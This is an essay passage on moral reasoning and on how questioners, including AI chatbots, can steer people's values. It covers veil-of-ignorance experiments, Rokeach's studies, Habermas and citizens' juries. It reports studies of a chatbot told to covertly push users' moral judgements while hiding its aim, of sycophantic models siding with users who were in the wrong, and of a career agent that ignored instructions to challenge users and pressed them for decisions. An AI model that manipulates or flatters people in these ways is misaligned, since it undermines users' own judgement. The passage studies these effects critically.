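One response is that the manager, instead of imagining herself as the colleague, could choose a rule as if she didn't know which of the people involved she was, as she might when looking for a wide equilibrium. Rawls called this the veil of ignorance and proposed it for choosing the principles of a just society. People behind it can't favour themselves, because they don't know who they are. In Rawls's version they don't know their own values either, so the manager wouldn't know that she puts family first. Experimenters can't remove people's values, so they hide or randomize only each person's position.

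Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. One used the trolley case in which pushing a man off a bridge would save five others. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing one in six. They then judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who hadn't done the exercise.

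The exercise also involves arithmetic and taking other people's perspectives, and either might have caused the shift. So in another experiment, with 735 people, everyone did a similar exercise about a self-driving car that could kill its one passenger or nine pedestrians. The veil group had a one in ten chance of being the passenger, the same as their chance of being any one of the pedestrians, while the comparison group had a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. The veil group was more willing to have the car save the nine, which suggests that the equal odds mattered. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma and in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity.

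These cases don't set the participants' own interests sharply against anyone else's, but a later experiment came closer. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Half had first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. The second and larger of their two studies analysed responses from 1,256 people.

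| Age of participant | Acceptable, without the exercise | Acceptable, after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The change among older people is striking, but the last figure comes from only 37 participants, after Huang and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check. With those people included, the figure was 55% of 74. It is also hard to be sure that self-interest explains the gap in the first column, because people over 60 may believe more firmly in waiting one's turn.

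Participants didn't always think that what they wanted for themselves under uncertainty was right. Behind a veil of ignorance, 77% wanted the younger patient to have the ventilator, but moments later only 61% of the same group called that choice morally acceptable.

The exercise is less decisive for the manager than it looks. If she is equally likely to be the nephew or the colleague, and both want the post equally, she has an even chance of getting it whichever rule she picks. The veil gives her a reason to favour merit only if she might also be someone on the team who has to work under the winner. Even then, she could have reason to favour the nephew if he badly needed the money and the team would hardly notice the difference.

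### Principles for an AI, and whether people stick to them

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested the veil on general principles. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies built around a tree-harvesting game. Each participant had one of four fields, some with far more trees than others, and earned a bonus for every tree. An AI assistant could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Participants chose the assistant's principle before or after learning which field was theirs. (The other players were bots, though most participants thought they were people.)

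In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but only about 200 people were analysed, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the others were bots. It wasn't statistically detectable when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts. People may need words such as "most disadvantaged" to start thinking about fairness. If so, the questioner's choice of words could matter as much as the veil.

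After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants now stood to lose by repeating their choice. Among these participants in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off chose the same principle again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their field. For those who had chosen the largest total harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

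This is some of the best evidence that people can adopt a norm by imagining other positions and then keep it when it works against their interests. But the comparison somewhat overstates the veil's effect. Many people who knew they had a poor field presumably chose to help the worst-off because they would benefit, so it isn't surprising that they switched when they got a better one. The extra round was also hypothetical. Participants had just explained in writing why they chose their principle, so those who had written about fairness may have wanted to sound consistent. The session in that study took about eleven minutes, and nobody asked them again on another day.

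People didn't keep to the choices they had made behind a veil of ignorance when their positions kept changing. In *People's preferences for inequality respond instantly to changes in status* (Vuletich, Gray and Payne, 2023), 138 people voted on how to divide rewards in a simulated society, first without knowing their status and then over five rounds in which chance decided it. Behind the veil, they preferred some inequality in favour of the top. Once they knew their places, those at the bottom wanted more equality and those at the top were satisfied, and people changed their minds as their status changed.

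Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) concludes that the preference for inequality that people express behind the veil deserves a lot of ethical weight, and that the demand for equality is the one to examine for selfish motives. But people at the top had a selfish motive for being satisfied. Their standing by the choice they made behind the veil is poor evidence of principle, because it required no sacrifice.

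People also reached different norms in different experiments. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman interpret their results as support for consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their outcomes. Most of Weidinger's participants behind the veil gave up a larger total to help the worst-off. The tasks differed, since Huang and colleagues gave people explicit equal odds and usually asked about lives. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of the veil on dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that its effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information.

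### Less selfish and further apart

The veil seems to reduce selfishness fairly reliably. Bernasconi, Longo and Maggian found in *When merit breeds luck (or not)* that people made less selfish choices about redistributing income when they didn't know their own place in the ranking, even after allowing for their attitude to risk. But what replaces the selfishness may depend on the person.

In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) had 320 people in a German laboratory make 36 choices about money for themselves and a passive partner. In each choice, one option paid the chooser 10 tokens less than the other and either raised or cut the partner's payment. Before learning whether they would be the chooser or the partner, some participants judged which option was morally right in each of the 36 choices.

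Among people who weren't told how others had chosen, stating their views roughly doubled what they gave up, from 37 tokens to 71. It also increased the spread between their choices by a third, because they gave up tokens for opposite purposes. Some thought it right to pay 10 tokens to raise a richer partner's payout from 120 to 204, while others thought it right to pay 10 to cut a richer partner's payout from 180 to 96. Of all the choosers who had stated their views, Kurschilgen classed 47% as favouring the largest total, 18% as favouring equality, 18% as favouring the poorer player and 14% as selfish.

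He had predicted this with a simple model, in which a person's choice is a weighted average of what pays best, what others do and what the person thinks right. If the three weights are α, β and γ, and two people who are otherwise alike have ideals x and y, their choices will differ by

γ / (α + β + γ) × |x − y|.

If the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and the two people's ideals are 100 tokens apart, their choices will be 25 tokens apart. If reflection raises the weight on their ideals from 1 to 3, the gap between their choices grows to 50 tokens, although neither has changed their mind about what is right.

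When real money was at stake, people chose more selfishly than their stated views implied, but mostly kept to the same kind of ideal. An on-screen reminder of those views may have helped. Telling people how earlier participants had chosen made no detectable difference, though those earlier choices were mostly selfish and so offered little example to follow.

Kurschilgen asked people what was right, whereas Huang and colleagues asked them what they would selfishly want. Asking the manager what is right while hiding her position from her may therefore reveal her own ideals more clearly than before. If she believes that families should look after their own, she could sincerely recommend nepotism from behind the veil, and accept it when she turned out to be the colleague.

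## How much of the change comes from the questioner?

The manager may recommend nepotism from behind the veil because she believes in it, but the questioner chose the question. A questioner makes such choices throughout a conversation, and these choices can change a person's values even if the questioner never states an opinion.

A questioner inevitably has some influence, because they choose what to ask about. The worry is steering, where a person's values change because of the questioner's choices and not for reasons the person would accept on learning of those choices. Suppose a question about the two resignations leads the manager to step aside. She can learn why the questioner asked it and still think the resignations are a good reason to step aside. But if she gave in because an assistant had asked her four times and she wanted to get on with her day, she would probably not stand by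 the change.

### Steering with questions

The manager has several conflicts besides the one about the promotion, and the questioner decides which to raise. A questioner who wants her to favour her nephew could start by asking why she has refused to lend her sister the deposit on a flat, when her sister paid for her studies. By the time they reach the promotion, she may already feel that she owes her family an apology.

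The questioner also decides what a question takes for granted. "If promotions go to the best performer, how can you give this one to your nephew?" assumes the merit rule, so the person answering has to defend the promotion. If the question is instead "If you'd give this one to your nephew, do you really believe promotions go to the best performer?", she has to defend the rule. Both questions describe the same conflict between the rule and the promotion, and she could consistently give up either one. But to give up the one the question assumes, she first has to notice the assumption.

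Then there is the choice of when to ask again and when to stop. Suppose the manager usually says that she would pass over her nephew, but says the opposite 14% of the time, roughly as often as people departed from their usual choice in the harder kidney cases. A questioner who wants the rarer answer can keep asking until she gives it. If her answers are independent, the chance of getting it within n attempts is

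1 − 0.86ⁿ,

which is 14% for one attempt, 36% for three and 53% for five. She would be sincere every time, and the conversation would end with her agreeing to promote him.

Real answers within one conversation aren't independent. She might repeat herself to seem consistent, in which case asking again would achieve less than the formula predicts, or she might give way because she can tell the questioner isn't satisfied. A questioner can also have this effect without planning to. An assistant that moves on whenever the user sounds decided, and asks again whenever she doesn't, will end more conversations on a decision than on a doubt.

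### Showing people a conflict in their own values

In the late 1960s Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, tried to change people's values by showing them inconsistencies within those values that they hadn't been aware of. In a 1971 article he contrasted this with two established methods, getting people to act against their values and telling them that people who mattered to them thought differently. Rokeach expected people to change if learning of the inconsistencies made them dissatisfied with themselves. He was therefore appealing to what they thought of their own conduct, much as Socrates did when he warned Callicles about being at odds with himself.

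Students ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, in order of importance. They then saw that other students at their university had ranked freedom at the top and equality well down the list. The experimenter commented that these other students seemed to care more about their own freedom than about other people's, and asked whether opponents of civil rights felt the same way. Participants could compare the other students' ranking with their own. Control groups ranked the values without the comparison or the comments.

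More than a year after the single session, students who had seen the comparison still ranked equality and freedom higher than they had at first. Some months after the session, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sent the students a letter inviting them to join, and considerably more of the treated students responded than of the control students. This is better evidence than most later studies offer, because joining cost money and the students had no reason to connect the letter with the experiment.

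The students re-ranked equality themselves, but Rokeach's team chose the direction of the change. Someone who ranks freedom first and equality eleventh hasn't contradicted herself, because she may think that freedom for everyone matters most and that equality is less urgent. The experimenter's comment turned the two rankings into a conflict by suggesting that a person who ranked them this way cared only about her own freedom. The same students had also ranked family security, and an experimenter with other aims could have told those who ranked it low that they seemed to care more about strangers than about their parents.

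In a thesis on value change, McLellan distinguished three kinds of information that the procedure gives people: their own rankings, their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation, which points out the supposed inconsistency. Only the first comes from the person. In the manager's case, her statement that promotions go to the best performer would be her own, but "so you care more about your sister's approval than about your team" would be the questioner's interpretation.

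Rokeach thought his results came from the method, not the particular values involved. Brown tested this by rewording the argument. When he replaced freedom with happiness but kept the reference to civil rights, people's ranking of equality still rose over six weeks, although their attitude to civil rights did not become more favourable. When he replaced the reference to civil rights as well, they changed no more than the control group. Brown suggested that mentioning civil rights had made people feel selfish, and that this feeling produced the change.

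Even if Brown was right that the procedure depended on shame about one particular subject, the change was not necessarily steering. A student who read a full description of the experiment could say that she had been selfish, was glad someone pointed it out, and still thought equality deserved a higher place. Many probably would have said so, but we can't tell how many from the follow-up results, since a change can also last because the person never looks back at how it came about.

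### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, gave a chatbot a direction and told it not to reveal it. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). One event was a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. About two weeks later, forty-seven of them rated all eight events again.

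For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the participant's rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about something else, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

The persuading chatbot's instructions explain how to steer someone by asking questions. They describe it as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and tell it to present considerations "through questions and comparisons", end each turn with a question, and never reveal the direction. If a participant thinks it was very wrong for the manager to promote his relative, the chatbot should bring up the manager's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the decision is reversible. If she thinks it hardly matters, the chatbot should bring up foreseeable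 harm, the duties of the manager's role and who else is affected. These are all reasonable things to ask about, but the participant wouldn't know that the chatbot had picked them based on the number she had entered.

| Direction of persuasion | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards stricter | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Towards more lenient | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
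| None (chat about another topic) | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

On average, ratings moved by about half a point when the chatbot argued for leniency and by more than a point when it argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings weren't statistically significant. Participants' views on how severely to punish the people in the stories changed much less consistently.

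The design has a problem because the chatbot tried to lower high starting ratings and raise low ones, and ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone who would normally rate an event 6 may give it an 8 on one occasion, and her next rating is then likely to be lower even if the chatbot has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

To check for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues divided the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed detectably during the five-minute chat about other topics, while the ratings in the persuasion conversations moved in both directions. This is good evidence that regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

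Teng and colleagues' check on whether the effect lasted is less convincing. Over the following two weeks, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the difference between them was shrinking, and some of the participants who became more lenient would have done so without the chatbot. Neither of their tests measures how much of the effect remained, because neither compares the whole change from first rating to last with the change in control ratings that started on the same side of 5.

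The experiment also had no group that discussed the events with a chatbot that wasn't told to push them either way. Five minutes of thinking about the manager and his relative might make a person's judgement less extreme, even if every question were open. The participants who talked about cats and dogs can't be used to test this, because nobody asked them to think about the event. So the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, but not how much of the change comes from being questioned.

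Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that they were unaware of the influence. The evidence is indirect, because a person can notice that a chatbot keeps making excuses for a manager and still find it pleasant. A better test would be to ask participants afterwards whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and in which direction.

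### Directions that nobody chose

A developer who doesn't want to influence anyone may still build an assistant that leans one way. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations in which one language model played a user and another the assistant. The conversations involved conflicts between two values from Schwartz's theory, such as concern for everyone's welfare and the pursuit of one's own status and control. Without instructions, the three assistant models generally leaned towards everyone's welfare over personal status and control, and towards independence over security, though sometimes only slightly.

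When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. But when Liscio and colleagues instructed the two models to push in opposite directions, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning usually prevailed. Some instructions seemed to work at first but lost their effect after a few turns. So a developer who tests an assistant on single replies could easily conclude that it is neutral or follows the user's values, when that may not hold for the rest of the conversation.

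The models were fairly small by current standards, and Liscio and colleagues measured values by analysing the assistants' internal activations, so the results don't show that any real user changed her mind. They do suggest that an assistant's own leanings could push the questioning in a direction nobody intended. An assistant that leans towards everyone's welfare might ask the manager a lot about her team and very little about her sister.

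### Asking people to decide, and asking again

In two 2025 studies, Serena Soh and colleagues tested a questioner that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Young adults in the United States reflected on their careers over four days. Some talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others answered nearly the same questions in an online form, as a kind of journal. Participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves.

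Both formats helped people from day to day. But in the second and larger study, which 224 people completed, those who had talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful about them than those who had kept the journal. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. The differences were small, and it isn't obvious that they were bad. A 25-year-old who has doubts about becoming an accountant may be right to have them. But the programme was meant to help people settle on a path, and the agent did this slightly less well than the journal, which gave no replies.

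To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, 2027) examined all 17,930 conversation turns from both studies. Two people coded a sample by hand, and language models that agreed well enough with them coded the rest. The codes recorded what the agent did, such as praising, challenging, or asking for a decision, and how firmly participants stated their plans.

In the larger study, the agent's instructions told it not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns, or about a third if one leaves out brief openers such as "Great". It did so about as often when they typed a few words as when they described a bad day. It challenged them in 1.2% of its turns, and more than half of the participants went through all four activities without a single challenge. In the smaller study, where the instructions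 didn't mention challenging anyone, the rate was 1.1%. (The human coders agreed least about what counted as a challenge, but on any reading there were very few.)

An agent that almost never points out a difficulty isn't practising the elenchus, even if it has been instructed to. The agent did follow rules that could be checked by counting, and kept most replies to two sentences when told to. Nepal and colleagues therefore suggest replacing instructions about manner with countable limits, such as no more than one phrase of praise per reply. They think better wording may not be enough to make the agent challenge people, and propose adding a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session.

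After Nepal and colleagues accounted for participants' initial doubts, the amount of praise participants received didn't predict how they felt at the end. More frequent requests for a decision from the agent did predict more doubt. In one exchange, the agent asked a participant whether seeking advice or applying widely was the better way to find a well-paid job. The participant said both. The agent agreed that combining them made sense, then asked which one they would realistically try first. The participant guessed they would start by asking for advice, maybe next week.

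When the agent asked people to decide, about 15% of their answers were not decisions, and it nearly always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but people worded these commitments less firmly than any others, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Nearly half of the agent's requests for a decision also included praise, often for one of the options. In the form, by contrast, people could write "both" and go on to the next question.

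The link between requests and doubt is observational. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so the people who got the most requests may just have been the least sure. The link remained after Nepal and colleagues controlled for how doubtful people were at the start and how long they talked. But it was the only result from 32 such tests that held up after they corrected for running so many, and it came from 107 people. Nepal and colleagues call decision pressure the best-supported explanation they have, and leave it to a future experiment to test whether it causes doubt.

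GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may challenge people more readily when told to. Only an audit of their transcripts would show whether they do. The repeated requests are less likely to depend on the model, because the activities required a decision at each step. An assistant told to help the manager "reach a conclusion about the promotion" could behave the same way. If she said she wanted to be fair to both candidates, it might ask which one she was leaning towards and take her answer as her view.

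### Agreeing with the user

In research on language models, sycophancy is the tendency to give people answers that please them even when the answers are wrong or harmful. The term covers several different things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers measured it in at least five ways. One was to ask a model "Are you sure?" and see whether it abandoned a correct answer. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the answers as flattery.

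In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models affect people when they affirm the user's actions or self-image, and not only the facts the user states. They gave eleven models posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in each of the chosen posts, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

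In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments, people who read sycophantic replies to an imagined dispute showed the same pattern. Whether the replies were warm or neutral, and whether people thought a human had written them, made no detectable difference.

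These figures compare two kinds of reply, so they don't measure how far the sycophantic model moved people from where they started. The other model may have caused part of the difference by making people less sure of themselves. Either way, a short conversation affected how people judged their own behaviour towards somebody who wasn't there. Cheng and colleagues also noted in an earlier version of their work that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

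Praise was harmless in the career study and agreement was not in this one, but the two studies measured different things. Nepal and colleagues counted praise, and couldn't tell whether the agent was endorsing bad ideas, since nobody could say which career was a mistake for a stranger. Everyone in their study also received some praise, so they couldn't see what happened without it. And a career plan seldom wrongs anyone, whereas the people in Cheng's experiments were deciding whether they owed someone an apology, as the manager may have to.

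Sycophancy is an easy form of steering to overlook because the person's opinions end up close to where they began. If the assistant tells the manager that looking after family shows good character, she may keep the same plan but lose the hesitation that might have led her to reconsider it.

### Reading a transcript for steering

A transcript of the conversation shows several of these choices, but not the person's private reasons for going along with them. Where she changes her mind, we can look at what came just before. If the manager says, "I'd forgotten that two people left after the last time," she has given a reason we can examine apart from the conversation. If she says, "I suppose so, yes," after the third request, the request is the only visible cause. Defending the decision later wouldn't show that the change was her own, since people will also defend answers they never gave.

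It helps to mark who introduced each premise. In the manager's case, "promotions go to the best performer" should appear in her own words before the questioner uses it against her. A premise from the questioner can be legitimate, because people learn from questions, but she should have had a real opportunity to reject it, which a question that already assumes the premise doesn't give her.

We can count repeated questions and praise in a transcript. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for a decision once, accept "both", "I'm not sure" or "later" as an answer, never praise an option while asking someone to choose, and leave any summary of the person's choices until the end. If an agent breaks these rules, that doesn't prove it steered the person, but it shows which of her commitments to treat with caution. It would be worth asking her about those again on another day.

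One can also count the questioner's challenges and note what each was about. A one-sided list is a reason for suspicion. So is an empty one, since a questioner who challenges nothing leaves her with whatever view she arrived with. But the two sides needn't receive the same number of challenges. If the nephew has falsified his sales figures, a good questioner will spend more time on that than on her sister's feelings.

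Some steering can't be seen in any single transcript. The persuading chatbot in Hong Kong asked about motives in one conversation and about harm in another, and a reader of either would probably have thought the questions sensible. The reader would have to compare the two to see that the chatbot chose its questions to move people away from their first answer. A developer could set up this comparison for an AI assistant by having it question two simulated managers, identical except that one initially wants to promote her nephew and the other wants to pass him over. If the assistant raises the resignations and the family debt with both, its questions depend on the case. If it raises only whichever one counts against the manager's plan, that might be ordinary Socratic practice or the Hong Kong chatbot's method, and the developer would need to read the assistant's instructions to tell which.

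Even then, the instructions are only part of the evidence, because the career agent ignored some of its instructions. Telling the manager about the questioner's choices may not settle the matter either. Suppose she learns that the assistant asks everyone in her position about resignations and never asks what their relatives have done for them. She may still think the resignations are a good reason to step aside. But until she considers what her own relatives have done for her, she can't say whether she would have decided differently.

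## What do other people add that questioning one person cannot?

So far the questioner knows the manager's relatives only through her memories, and the colleague only through her opinion of the colleague's record. The questioner can ask her to imagine what they would say. Whether that is enough to find a shared norm depends on what they would add if they spoke for themselves.

### Habermas's objection

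Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, argues that private reflection cannot show a moral norm to be valid. He is answering Kant, whose categorical imperative tells each person to act only on rules they could will everyone to follow. A person can apply this in private, as the manager can with the universalization test. According to Habermas, Kant allowed this because he assumed anyone can imagine themselves in anyone else's situation. That assumption is fairly safe among people who lead similar lives and want similar things, but people who don't are likely to assume the others share their own concerns.

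Habermas therefore replaces Kant's test with a principle about discussion, (D). A norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as participants in a discussion of what to do. Under another principle, (U), they consider the foreseeable effects, including side effects, that everyone following the norm would have on each person's interests and values. The norm is valid if they could all accept those effects together and without coercion.

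The manager accepts the norm "Every manager may favour relatives" even when she imagines losing out under it. To meet (U), she would also have to find out whether her colleague and her nephew could accept it. The nephew might object because he could spend years wondering if he had earned his job. Their agreement would have to rest on reasons. If the colleague stopped objecting in return for a bonus, Habermas would call that a contract, in which each side looks after its own interests.

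Habermas also sets conditions for the discussion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of them. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them. Few offices meet these conditions. The manager writes the colleague's appraisal, so "I'm fine with it" may mean very little when the colleague says it to her. The colleague might answer more frankly in a confidential talk with a questioner than in a meeting of everyone involved.

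The philosopher Christopher McMahon asks what it means to judge a norm together. If people make up their own minds and their judgements happen to coincide, one person could in principle have worked out the answer. If everyone must wait for the others before judging, nobody has a reason to judge at all. McMahon adds that this stricter version makes it impossible to break a norm, because anyone who departs from the norm also ends the agreement that makes it valid. His objection to the stricter version seems right, since a manager who agrees to stay out of decisions about relatives and later promotes her nephew has plainly broken a rule. But Habermas could accept a weaker version, in which each person judges for themselves after hearing from the others and having a chance to reply.

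Critics also point out that nobody can hold a discussion with everyone a norm affects. A rule about promotions affects people who haven't joined the firm yet, and some norms affect people who haven't been born. Habermas lets participants speak for those who are absent by imagining their point of view. But two people speaking for everybody are doing much the same as one person thinking hard, and it's hard to see why their conclusion should carry more authority. This is a strong objection to the claim that real discussion is always better, but it doesn't excuse the manager from talking to a colleague who sits a few desks away.

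### Information and consent

Suppose the colleague turned down a job elsewhere last year because the manager had hinted that the senior post would soon be free. The manager may have forgotten the hint. A questioner who had interviewed the colleague could remind the manager of it, and she would learn as much as if the colleague had told her. An assistant that knows only the manager's side can't do this, but it can suggest that she ask the colleague.

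Some information emerges only when people talk to each other. Habermas expects participants to revise their descriptions of themselves and of others as the discussion goes on. The colleague might start by saying they want the post, then realise on hearing the manager's reasons that they could accept losing it but not reporting to someone they had trained. A questioner's interview from the day before would no longer describe their view accurately.

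Consent is different, because nobody can give it on another person's behalf. Habermas calls each individual's yes or no "nonsubstitutable". Someone who takes a friend's car without asking hasn't borrowed it, even if she correctly predicts that the friend would have said yes. The manager might predict her colleague's answer just as well, but the colleague could still complain that she never asked.

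Another reason Habermas treats agreement on norms as special is that he thinks people partly discover valid norms and partly make them, and they can't make them without taking part. For example, if a team agrees to fill posts by length of service, the agreement, unlike engineers' agreement that a bridge will hold, is part of what makes the rule binding on the team's members.

People only have to be *able* to accept a shared norm, so correctly predicting that they could accept it is in principle enough to identify one. Their actual consent is evidence that the prediction is correct, and it also gives them a say in the rules they live under. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the colleague may agree out of fear, or without knowing how the manager rated the two candidates.

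Giving everyone a veto wouldn't work either, because the nephew could block a merit rule simply because he would lose by it. (U) reduces this problem because it concerns the effects of everyone following the norm, not who gets one particular job. The manager could do something similar by asking the colleague "What would this do to you?" to get information, and "Is there a way of deciding this that you'd accept even if you lost?" The second question is closer to seeking consent, because the colleague can answer no.

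### A jury and a rainforest road

Habermas expects a lot from discussion, but people may do much of their rethinking before it starts. In January 2000, a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through World Heritage rainforest. In *Deliberation in the wilderness*, Niemeyer used the jury to study how people form policy preferences when conditions are close to the democratic ideal.

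Goodin and Niemeyer found in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer think much of the deliberation in the information phase happened inside the jurors' heads, and that theorists of democracy have paid too much attention to talk.

This result is encouraging for anyone who questions people one at a time, but one jury is weak evidence, since juries of this kind usually have only 12 to 16 members. The information phase also came first, when opinions may have been easiest to change. To separate the effects of information and discussion, researchers would need a comparison group that received the same information but didn't discuss it. Even during the information phase, the jurors weren't entirely on their own, because they knew they would soon have to explain themselves to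 one another.

A juror can also change her opinion about the track without changing her values. If she cares most about preserving the forest, she might favour stabilising the track to keep run-off from the reef, then switch to closing the track when she learns that the reef isn't the main long-term problem. She has applied the same value to better information. The manager might do the same after learning about the forgotten hint.

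Researchers later measured opinions in three citizens' juries on wind farms, at the start and again after the information, reflection and discussion phases. The information phase consistently had the largest influence, as in Queensland. But the size and direction of the changes also depended on who was on the jury, so the other jurors seem to have mattered.

*Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* (2007) found no such effect of information. It surveyed a random sample of citizens before and after they met in November 2002 to consider a bill of rights, and those with more exposure to the information were no more likely to change their attitudes. Feeling fairly treated and identifying with the group didn't predict attitude change either, so the result doesn't favour discussion over information.

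A blog post, *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), mentions research in which people who discussed the evidence changed their minds more than people who only received it. The post treats this as a danger, because a group can magnify one member's bad argument. The worry comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who showed why independent judgements are valuable. If eleven jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them follow the first to speak, the figure falls to 60%.

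Condorcet's result assumes that the jurors' question has a right answer that doesn't depend on what they agree on. This holds for whether run-off damages a reef, but it holds less well for how a team should fill its posts if Habermas is right that agreement is part of what makes a norm valid. So the manager's colleagues might do best to judge the facts about the candidates independently and then choose a rule together.

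Goodin (2003) drew a bolder conclusion, calling for "democratic deliberation within". Millions of people can't all talk to each other, so he suggested that they imagine one another's perspectives instead. Habermas thought Kant took this same step too easily. The Queensland jury doesn't settle the disagreement between Goodin and Habermas, because it shows when people changed their minds but not whether they had imagined one another correctly.

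### Judging other people's values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to reach a common result by questioning people privately, without a discussion. They recruited 500 Americans matched to the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that a user might send to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent asked for help with a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework. The third asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

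Participants said what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and then answered GPT-4's questions about it. If someone replied with a slogan, the next question could be what good thing it was meant to protect, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for living by it. The questions were meant to identify values, which here are things a person pays attention to in a choice and cares about for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

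GPT-4 summed up the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

GPT-4 then wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues used "wiser" to mean that the new value clarified what was important about the old one, or balanced it with something else that mattered. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

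Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgements even though nobody compared it with B. On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top under PageRank, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. It was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts. But the value came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations with these participants (22%), and they tested this on one topic.

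The 97% figure shows that GPT-4 could turn almost anyone's answers into a card that person accepted, but not that the person would have produced the same card a week later or with a different interviewer. Half of the participants finished the whole process within 15 minutes.

The method also removes some disagreements by definition. "Abortion is murder" doesn't count as a value, so the interviewer looks for something more personal behind it. But a person who says it may mean exactly that, and the graph then leaves out her dispute with people who deny it. The question also made agreement easier, because people who want opposite abortion laws may still agree that a chatbot should listen to a frightened girl.

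The paper's abstract reports that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, but each participant judged only the position of their own value, not the whole graph of 85 values. Klingefjord and colleagues showed them their value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether theirs had ended up in a fair position. Even so, it is impressive that so few people minded seeing someone else's value placed above their own. The researchers also ran two comparison groups on pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, and participants there gave lower ratings on every relevant question.

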